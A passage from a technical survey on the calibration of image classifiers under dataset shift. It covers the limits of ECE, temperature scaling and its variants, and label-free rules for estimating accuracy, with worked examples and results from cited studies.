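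Some of these figures depend on how the test handles missing classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Minderer and colleagues kept only the scores for those classes. Removing classes raises the probabilities of the rest, as removing frogs did for STL-10. With all 1,000 scores, the same network would have a different confidence and probably a different ECE.

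These results seem to contradict those of Ovadia and colleagues because they compare model families, whereas Ovadia and colleagues compared corrections to the same model. A correction can make a ResNet look well calibrated on ImageNet without making it more robust to shift, while a ViT may be better calibrated than a ResNet on both the original and the new images. Calibration on the source dataset may therefore be a useful guide for choosing between model families but a poor one for choosing between corrections.

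It is also a poor guide for choosing between similar designs. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 117,702 trained convolutional networks and ranked the designs by ECE after training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a small version of ImageNet. The ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the one on CIFAR-100 and none with the one on ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was negative. Each network was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the study did not test dataset shift, but it shows that how well a design is calibrated depends on the dataset.

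Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a user should prefer the more accurate network or the better calibrated one, if the user ignores the least confident predictions and incurs a fixed penalty for each one ignored. Of two BiT networks, the more accurate one gave a lower total penalty as long as the user ignored no more than about 70% of its predictions. This test gives calibration little weight, because the user can find the least confident predictions as long as the confidences are in the right order, even if they are all too high. Someone who multiplies a stated probability by the penalty for an error needs the probability itself to be right.

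### Pretrained networks that are underconfident

The earlier studies mostly found that networks were overconfident and became more so under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a different pattern when comparing three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). The newer three came out in 2022 and 2023, and all were pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet categories before final training on the usual 1,000.

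On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer networks' calibration errors were mostly underconfidence, meaning that their predictions were correct more often than their confidence implied.

Under shift, the two groups moved in opposite directions:

| New dataset | Newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT, EVA) | Older networks (ResNet, ViT, Swin) |
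|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 | ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 |
| ImageNet-C | ECE fell as corruption became more severe | ECE rose as corruption became more severe |
| ImageNet-A | ECE roughly stable, and slightly lower for ConvNeXt | ECE rose considerably |

Hekler and colleagues present this as improved robustness, but explain that much of it comes from two errors offsetting each other. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but improves that of an underconfident one.

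Two invented classifiers illustrate this. Their figures on the source dataset are close to those of ViT and ConvNeXt. The two classifiers lose the same number of points of accuracy and of confidence on each new dataset. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | A: accuracy | A: confidence | A: gap | B: accuracy | B: confidence | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
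| Source | 82% | 86% | +4 | 86% | 77% | −9 |
| New | 70% | 81% | +11 | 74% | 72% | −2 |
| Harder | 52% | 74% | +22 | 56% | 65% | +9 |

If each classifier errs in the same direction at every level of confidence, its ECE is the size of the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. A's ECE rises from 0.04 on the original dataset to 0.11 on the new one and 0.22 on the harder one. B's ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02 on the new dataset, although B has adjusted to the shift no better than A. On the harder dataset, B's ECE returns to 0.09, but B is now overconfident, whereas it was underconfident on the original dataset.

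ECE could therefore stay stable on ImageNet-A despite a similar change. Plots of accuracy against confidence can show such a change. In Hekler and colleagues' plots, the newer networks were generally close to calibrated or slightly overconfident under shift, except for ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident even under severe shift.

Hekler and colleagues also judge from these plots that the newer networks moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones. The ECE changes on ImageNet-V2 are not enough to confirm this. If the newer networks stayed underconfident there, their gaps moved by about two to four points, within the older networks' range of about two to five.

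Minderer and colleagues had already found one such family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was underconfident on ImageNet and whose ECE fell as corruption increased. After temperature scaling on ImageNet removed the underconfidence, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did for every other family. Hekler and colleagues found a related effect in EVA, which was worse calibrated on ImageNet-V2 after correction on ImageNet than without it.

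One possible cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to predict, say, 90% for the labelled class and a little for each of the others. Of the model families that Minderer and colleagues compared, only NoisyStudent was trained with it. They also trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with some smoothing always had the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity. Smoothing had only made the networks less confident, which helped when the lower confidence happened to match the shift.

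The cause in the newer networks is less certain, because Hekler and colleagues tested one trained version of each design, and these differed in architecture, pretraining and data augmentation. When they retrained some of the networks on photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate on corrupted pictures, as usual, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. This suggests that the unusual pattern on ImageNet came from the training rather than the architecture. A user who retrains one of these networks on another source dataset therefore cannot assume that it will behave the same way.

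### Fine-tuning CLIP

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy on new datasets while making calibration worse. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2024) shows this for CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, with accuracy and ECE averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT are designed to keep CLIP's accuracy on new datasets from falling during fine-tuning. LP-FT trains the last layer before the rest of the network, and FLYP keeps matching pictures with captions as in pretraining. In one comparison, all three methods had higher average accuracy on the new datasets than either untuned CLIP or ordinary fine-tuning, but they also had a higher ECE there than untuned CLIP.

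Oh and colleagues looked for quantities on the source dataset that limit both kinds of error on a new one. Their result has the form

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \hat\varepsilon_{\text{source}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \lambda + (\text{a term that shrinks with more data}).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between the classifier's probability and that of an ideal calibrated predictor, $d$ is the number of features the classifier uses, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any classifier of that type could have on the two datasets. $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix, is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. If two features always rise and fall together on source pictures, the classifier can't learn from them which one matters, and the two may not move together in a new dataset. The same right-hand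 side also bounds a quantity that includes the squared classification error.

The proof covers two classes under covariate shift and assumes that each feature has the same distribution in both datasets and that every pair of features is Gaussian. Real photographs are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, so the bound is better treated as a reason to experiment than as a guarantee.

The paper's own method, CaRot, adds a penalty to fine-tuning that keeps the features from becoming redundant. It also trains the network partly on the softer predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, to discourage overconfidence. CaRot had higher accuracy and lower ECE on the new datasets than the earlier methods, so fine-tuning does not inevitably harm calibration. However, these results are averages over five datasets, so they are a poor guide to any one of them, and ImageNet-V2 is a much milder shift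 than ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet.

### Bins and small test sets

All these comparisons rely on ECE, which has faults that matter more under shift. For example, it is too high on small test sets. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin differs by chance from the mean confidence. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

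Minderer and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a version of ECE that squares the differences. In a bin with $n_i$ images, the expected excess is

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\big(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\big),$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $A$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the images in the bin have the same confidence, only $\text{Var}[A] = a(1-a)$ remains, where $a$ is the accuracy in the bin. The excess is therefore larger with fewer images per bin, and also when accuracy is closer to 50%.

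Both conditions tend to get worse when a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on CIFAR-10.1, which is five times smaller and harder. For the usual ECE with $M$ equally full bins and $n$ images, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all close to its accuracy $a$ would have an ECE of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.007 on 10,000 images at 95% accuracy and 0.025 on 2,000 images at 85% accuracy. With 100 bins, the values are about 0.017 and 0.06, so the ECE more than triples in both cases with no change in calibration. This upward bias is smaller for a real network that is almost certain about most images, because whether it classifies those images correctly varies less. Measuring the source ECE on 2,000 randomly chosen test images, with the same number of bins, would make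 the comparison fairer, although the difference in accuracy would still have an effect.

Using fewer bins only partly solves the problem, because over- and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin, as in the example with five images. Minderer and colleagues found that among BiT networks after temperature scaling, the more accurate ones looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others. Tao and colleagues tried between 5 and 500 bins and found that ECE rose with the number of bins, especially after temperature scaling. It then roughly doubled at 100 bins and was about five times as high at 500. This is what one would expect if temperature scaling left little real miscalibration and most of the measured error was due to chance.

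ECE also depends on which images are in the test set. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives an example where the true probability of class 1 for an input $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but the model predicts $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. At $x = 0$, both are 0.5. At $x = 1$, the model predicts 0.993 and the true probability is 0.731. If the inputs move from around 0 towards 1, the measured error grows, even though the model's error at each input stays the same. The paper proposes another measure, CKCE, which is meant to be less sensitive to such changes. ECE's dependence on the test images is useful for deciding how far to trust a classifier on a new dataset, but judging whether the classifier itself is better requires a measure that does not change with the mix of images.

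Finally, ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Reporting average confidence next to accuracy easily fixes this, and would have shown that the difference between them for classifier B had moved from −9 to +9. It also provides a check on the reported ECE, which can never be smaller than the absolute difference between the two.

### Images with more than one reasonable label

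Even with unlimited test images, measured calibration depends on how people chose the labels. Suppose that 80% of people call each picture in a blurry set a cat and 20% call it a dog. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 matches those proportions exactly. If the dataset records the majority answer, the classifier is right every time and looks underconfident by 20 points. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, the classifier is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. Two datasets could therefore give different ECEs for the same classifier on the same pictures.

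In the preprint *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the size of this problem on CIFAR-10, using the roughly 50 human judgements per picture that Peterson and colleagues collected. He trained three sizes of ResNet and corrected their confidence by fitting a temperature either to single labels or to the full spread of human answers. The temperatures fitted to the human answers were 26% to 32% higher, which means lower confidence.

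Fitting the temperature to human answers instead of single labels slightly lowered the Brier score against the human answers, from 0.139 to 0.136 for a ResNet-50. Across the three networks, the difference was 0.002 to 0.003. The ECE against single labels was slightly higher with the temperature fitted to human answers, at 0.022 compared with 0.020. On language tasks where people disagree much more, the average difference in Brier score was 0.079.

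The small effect on CIFAR-10 is plausible because the students who labelled it followed written rules and most of its images are clear. Dogah's test images all came from CIFAR-10, so the effect may be larger on a dataset with smaller objects or less strict labelling.

Labels that break the source dataset's rules affect measured calibration more directly. In the earlier example based on CINIC-10's cows labelled "deer", a classifier that perfectly follows CIFAR-10's rules has an accuracy of about 95%. If its confidence is always 0.99, it looks overconfident by four points. Lowering its confidence would improve its ECE on that dataset, but it would then be underconfident on every picture that CIFAR-10's rules cover.

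## Correcting confidence and estimating accuracy on the new dataset

If a classifier is overconfident on a new dataset, its user can lower its confidence without retraining it. The right amount depends on the classifier's accuracy on the new images, which is unknown if they have no labels. Correcting confidence is therefore closely related to estimating accuracy, and even a few labels from the new dataset make both much easier.

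### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses one number, the temperature $T$, to correct every prediction. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled images that the classifier has not trained on, called the calibration set.
2. Run the classifier on them and save the raw scores $z_{i,k}$ for each image $i$ and class $k$.
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these images:

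$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{i,k}/T)}$$

4. Divide the scores of every later image by $T^*$ before applying softmax.

The table shows one image with scores of 4 for "airplane", 2 for "bird" and 0 for "ship".

| Temperature | Airplane | Bird | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | <0.001 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
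| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The predicted class is "airplane" in every row. Temperature scaling cannot change a prediction or the accuracy, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, and so does softmax. If a classifier gives the same scores to hard images, on which it is too confident, and easy images, on which it is not confident enough, any temperature that improves calibration on one group worsens it on the other.

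### Why a source temperature is wrong for the new dataset

The earlier two-class classifier, with a constant confidence of 0.98, has two scores that always differ by $\ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89$. The loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so the best temperature is $3.89/\ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.32$ on the source images, where accuracy is 95%, and $3.89/\ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.81$ on the new images, where accuracy is 80%. With the source temperature, the classifier's confidence on the new images is 0.95, so it is still overconfident by 15 points, compared with 18 before the correction.

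Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, showed this dependence on accuracy using only ImageNet images. Their ResNet-152 made about 27 mistakes for every 100 correct answers on the original calibration set. They selected images to make calibration sets with other ratios of mistakes to correct answers, fitted a temperature on each, and measured calibration on ordinary ImageNet test images. Calibration was generally good when the ratio was close to the original and worse when it was very different.

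Temperature scaling can fail almost completely under a strong shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on each network's features, fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per collection, and then added artificial clouds to the test images. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

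These networks had an average ECE of less than 0.04 on clean images, so there was little for the temperature to correct there. Temperature scaling has more to offer when a network is already overconfident on the images used for fitting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report much larger effects for ordinary networks:

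| New dataset | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.412 | 0.133 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.419 | 0.057 |

Temperature scaling helped on five of the six datasets but did considerable harm on Tiny-ImageNet-C. The images used to fit the temperature may explain part of the variation. Camelyon17 and iWildCam, for example, include validation images from other hospitals or cameras as well as from the source, and a temperature fitted on the images from other hospitals or cameras would suit the new test set better.

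### With labelled images from the new dataset

The most direct remedy is to label some of the new images and fit the temperature on them. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) trained a small network, LeNet-5, on two collections of handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Calibrating it with labeled photographs of house numbers lowered its ECE from 0.619 to 0.010.

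The same labels also give an estimate of accuracy. If a classifier is right on 80% of the new images, a random sample of 100 labeled images gives a 95% confidence interval of about eight percentage points either way, and 400 give about four. Samples of these sizes can reveal a 20-point drop but are too small to choose between two similar classifiers. The sample has to be drawn at random from the new dataset, because labeling only the clearest images would overstate the accuracy.

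### With unlabelled images from the new dataset

Unlabelled images show what the new dataset looks like but not which predictions are right, so the methods below also rely on an assumption about the shift.

**Importance weighting** is for covariate shift, where $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. It weights each source image by the density ratio $w(x)$ introduced earlier, so that common kinds of new image count for more. For any loss $\ell$,

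$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(X,Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)].$$

Minimising the weighted loss on source images therefore gives the temperature that suits the new dataset. To estimate $w$, researchers can train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of images from each and gives an image a probability $d$ of coming from the new dataset, the estimated weight is $d/(1-d)$. For example, an image with $d = 0.75$ gets a weight of 3.

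Large weights make the result unstable, a criticism that Dong and colleagues repeat. Suppose that small, distant airplanes are 1% of the source images and 20% of the new ones. In a calibration set of 1,000 source images, ten would show such airplanes, and each would have a weight of 20. One more mistake among those ten would change the estimated accuracy by two percentage points.

Importance weighting has the same limits as the multicalibration guarantees. It can correct for a change in the mix of familiar subclasses, but not for unfamiliar subclasses or different labelling rules, both of which are likely when moving from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10.

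**Prior correction** is for label shift, where class proportions change but the pictures within each class do not. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new proportion to the old one and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat p'_k = \frac{\hat p_k\,\pi_{\text{new},k}/\pi_{\text{source},k}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,\pi_{\text{new},j}/\pi_{\text{source},j}}$$

In the earlier example of blurry cats and dogs, this correction lowers the probability of "cat" from 2/3 to about 18%. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class.

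The new class proportions are unknown, but we can estimate them from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of source cats and 90% of source dogs. If a share $\pi$ of the new images are cats, it should predict "cat" for a share $q = 0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$ of them, so $\pi = (q - 0.1)/0.8$.

This goes wrong when the kind of images in a class changes. Suppose the new dataset also has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the cats are unfamiliar and the classifier recognises only 70% of them. It now predicts "cat" for $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 40\%$ of the images, and the formula gives $\pi = 37.5\%$ instead of the true 50%. Prior correction then lowers the probability of "cat", although the classifier was already missing too many cats. CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 are both balanced, so no prior correction should be applied between them.

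**Expectation consistency** asks for less than importance weighting does. Dong and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, a given set of stated probabilities $s$ is equally well calibrated on both datasets exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[P(Y=k \mid X)\mid S=s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[P(Y=k \mid X)\mid S=s\big] \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

Images that the classifier gives the same probability may look completely different in the two datasets, as long as their average true probability is the same. In the paper's example, each input is a single number $x$, and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of $1 - 0.25x^2$ when the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. Inputs of $-1$ and $1$ both get 0.75, but their true probability is 0.5. The source dataset has more inputs near $-1$ and the new one has more near $1$, but in both datasets the classifier is overconfident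 by 25 points on inputs it gives 0.75.

Dong and colleagues use this condition in training by adding a second output layer that estimates the true class probabilities. They sort source and new images into groups with similar confidence and penalise the network when the average estimates differ between the datasets. The table gives the ECE of LeNet-5 on three collections of digits, each tested after training on the other two. TransCal uses importance weighting, and PseudoCal blends pictures to make artificial new images.

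| New dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.218 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

Expectation consistency did best among the methods that use no new labels, although PseudoCal was slightly better for one of the other networks on USPS. An ECE of 0.215 on house numbers is still very high. One likely reason is that the second output layer learned the class probabilities from source labels. If it is wrong about unfamiliar digits, the penalty compares the wrong averages. The method also requires $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, so it does not help with differences in labelling.

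Zou and colleagues use the new images in a simpler way. They fit one temperature, $T_{\text{easy}}$, on the ordinary calibration set and another, $T_{\text{hard}}$, on a subset with ten wrong predictions for every right one. They then combine them:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration set}}$$

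If average confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.75, and temperatures of 1.25 and 5 combine to about 1.54. The paper reports that this generally improved three existing correction methods under shift without harming source calibration. But the method depends on the classifier becoming less confident on harder images. For the classifier whose confidence is always 0.98, $\alpha$ is 1 and the method returns the source temperature.

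### With several source datasets

If labelled images are available from several hospitals, cameras or websites, researchers can study how the best temperature varies between them. Multi-domain temperature scaling fits a temperature for each source and trains a model to predict it from the images. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this highly impractical because it requires several sources that together represent the shifts the classifier will encounter later. For example, data from three hospitals with similar scanners are little help in choosing a temperature for a fourth hospital with a very different scanner.

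Wald and colleagues (2021) instead propose training a single classifier to be calibrated on every source, because misleading clues tend to vary in strength between sources. If a green background means "deer" 95% of the time in one source and 60% in another, a classifier that relies on it with a fixed confidence will be miscalibrated on at least one of them. Requiring calibration on both discourages use of the background. It does not discourage use of a clue that is equally reliable in every source and fails only in the new dataset.

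### With source data alone

Developers often know nothing about the new dataset when training ends. They can then only make the classifier less confident in general, or less confident on unusual images.

Label smoothing makes the training labels slightly uncertain. Entropy regularisation keeps the ordinary labels but subtracts $\alpha H(\hat p)$ from the loss, where $H(\hat p) = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k$ is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Both discourage very confident predictions during training.

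Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature for each image. It measures how far the image's features are from those of known images at several layers of the network, and lowers confidence more for unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues try to make the network rely less on fine detail, which often changes between datasets. Late in training, they remove some of the detail from part of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does. This alone made their network underconfident on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.115. They therefore compare two gradients at each training step: $g$, which reduces the main loss, and $c$, which reduces the calibration error on unaltered images. If the two conflict ($g \cdot c < 0$), they remove the conflicting part of $g$:

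$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

If the step is small enough, following $g'$ should not increase the source calibration error. The full method had an ECE of 0.007 on CIFAR-10 in the same experiment. In the main comparison, it lowered the ECE of an ordinary DenseNet from 0.235 to 0.090 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.122 to 0.024 on Camelyon17.

Mixup, a much older method, reached 0.026 on Camelyon17, so the new method improved only slightly on existing methods there. The new method can also reduce accuracy. For a small Vision Transformer on Camelyon17, it lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.101 but reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 76.0%.

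The same experiments show why success on artificial corruptions is weak evidence of success on other shifts. AugMix, which trains on strongly altered pictures, had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, at 82.5%. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, its accuracy was only 49.1%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary training.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried two alternatives to temperature scaling on their cloudy images. Ensembles of five linear layers helped at the middle cloud level but still left large errors, and for one network they made ECE worse at the highest level. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which represents a range of possible functions instead of one, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

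### Eight realistic shifts and 420 models

Roschewitz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods on realistic shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four tasks use photographs. Living17 and Entity30 test models on unseen subclasses, another task tests them on images from wildlife cameras in new places, and the fourth tests photograph classifiers on drawings, paintings and other kinds of picture. The other four tasks are medical and use mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph-node tissue, with shifts to new scanners, hospitals, patients or staining methods.

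The researchers trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. They combined five training losses with ten methods of correcting confidence after training. They kept the strengths of label smoothing and entropy regularisation the same for every task, because a real user could not tune them on a new, unlabelled dataset.

#### Adding unrelated pictures to the calibration set

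The most effective correction for single models was to add pictures of textures, such as woven or bubbly surfaces, to the source images before fitting the temperature. The textures belonged to none of the classes, so the researchers gave each picture a uniform label, with a probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes. This favors less confident predictions and so raises the temperature.

The two-class classifier with a constant confidence of 0.98 shows how this works. Suppose that the calibration set has 1,000 source images, 95% of which it classifies correctly, and that 100 textures are added. If the classifier is equally confident about the textures, the best confidence for the whole set is

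$$\frac{1{,}000\times 0.95 + 100\times 0.5}{1{,}100} = 0.909.$$

Raising the temperature from 1.32 to 1.69 reduces the classifier's overconfidence from 15 points to 11 on a new dataset where its accuracy is 80%. On the source dataset, it was calibrated at 1.32 but is underconfident by four points at 1.69.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that using textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical images, which look nothing like textures. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a method designed for shift that sets a separate temperature for each image. When all the methods used textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant, so adding textures seems to matter more than the choice of method.

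The best number of textures depended on the task, but about 10% of the size of the calibration set was a good compromise for most. The textures help because most of these classifiers were overconfident under shift. They contain no information about the new dataset, so they can't show how much to reduce confidence. An underconfident network, like the ConvNeXt described earlier, might need its confidence raised instead.

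#### Changing the training loss

Without any correction after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. Neither method was as consistent alone. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination halved the ECE under shift compared with ordinary training. But once the researchers corrected the models' confidence after training, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary one, so a user who plans to apply temperature scaling has little reason to change the loss.

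Density-aware calibration helped considerably with mammograms, made some combinations worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 or chest X-rays.

Roschewitz and colleagues found on five tasks that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the source dataset, especially with textures. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a classifier will process images from each dataset.

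Fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and a comparison of model sizes suggested that this was due to pretraining rather than size. Textures still helped the fine-tuned models, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of source and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

#### Ensembles need a different correction

Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration under shift, whichever correction was used. Correcting each model before averaging gave better calibration under shift than correcting the average, but correcting the average usually gave better calibration on the source dataset.

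A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence. If each model is calibrated on the source dataset, their average tends to be underconfident there, which can offset some of the overconfidence on the new dataset. Correcting the ensemble's confidence after averaging removes this underconfidence.

The same reasoning may explain why textures often made ensembles worse, both on the source dataset and under shift. Textures and averaging both lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling for each member of an ensemble, without textures. Ensembles of fine-tuned models corrected this way had the best calibration overall.

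### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several rules estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images from its predictions alone. The table applies four of them to classifier A from the earlier calibration example, whose accuracy falls from 82% to 70% and average confidence from 86% to 81%. The rules can use all of these numbers except the 70%.

| Rule | Calculation | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
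| Mean confidence | Average confidence on the new images | 81% | The classifier is calibrated on average on the new dataset |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | Source accuracy minus the fall in average confidence: 82 − (86 − 81) | 77% | Accuracy falls by as many points as confidence |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 82% of source images have a confidence above 0.72, and 74% of new images do | 74% | The share of images above the threshold still equals accuracy |
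| Agreement | Pairs of classifiers agree less often on the new images, by 0.35 on the probit scale, so lower source accuracy by the same amount | 71% | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line |

ATC chooses its threshold on labelled source images so that the share of images above it equals the source accuracy. ATC's accuracy estimate is correct when, on each dataset, the number of correctly classified images below the threshold equals the number of misclassified images above it, even if the threshold doesn't fully separate the two groups.

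The agreement rule needs several classifiers. For each pair, researchers count how often the two predict the same class, separately on the source images and the new ones. This requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that, when accuracies on two datasets follow a line on the probit scale, the rates of agreement between neural networks often follow a line with nearly the same slope $u$ and intercept $v$. Researchers can therefore fit $u$ and $v$ to the agreement rates and use them to estimate accuracy on the new dataset from source accuracy. In the table, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is −0.35. The rule fails if the classifiers share a mistake. For example, if they all learned to call any animal in a field a horse, they will agree that a cow in a field is a horse.

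A rule can also give a good estimate by luck. The accuracy of the underconfident classifier B fell from 86% to 74%, and its mean confidence fell from 77% to 72%. Using mean confidence to estimate accuracy therefore gives 72%, only two points too low. DoC gives 81%, seven points too high, although it takes the source accuracy into account.

### How well the rules rank classifiers

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues compared ten such rules on 29 new datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated performance and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows some of the results. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same after a slight change to the picture.

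| New dataset | ATC | DoC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| STL-10 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

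ATC, neighbourhood invariance and agreement worked reasonably well on most of the related photograph collections. Only four of the ten rules had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and STL-10, compared with nine on the artificially corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Earlier papers had mostly tested such rules on artificial corruptions, which made the rules look more reliable than they are.

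These correlations measure only how well each method ranks the models. A rule that overestimated every accuracy by 20 points would still score 1, so the table does not show how close any estimate is to the true accuracy. The very low scores for DoC on CINIC-10 and STL-10 may also be due to how DoC was calculated. Yu and colleagues describe it as the difference in average confidence alone, without source accuracy added, which indicates how much accuracy a model has lost, not how accurate it is.

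The agreement rule ranked classifiers best where accuracy on the new dataset has a strong linear relationship with source accuracy, as on ImageNet-V2. On Camelyon17, where classifiers with the same source accuracy differ widely in accuracy at the new hospital, its ranking was closer to the reverse of the true one. CINIC-10 also has a strong linear relationship, but the correlation between the rule's ranking and the true one was only 0.79. This may be because the 57 CIFAR-10 models were all fully trained and had similar accuracy, so small errors could change their order.

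The rules work poorly on CelebA because networks make confident mistakes there. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, while the test photographs are mainly of blond men. Ordinarily trained networks tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence, so their predictions give little sign of the errors. None of the ten rules had a correlation above 0.7.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether smaller groups of images cause failures by themselves. They applied five rules separately to each class of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the groups had no such misleading clue. The failures did not recur; ATC's correlations, for example, ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

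### Why no rule can work for every shift

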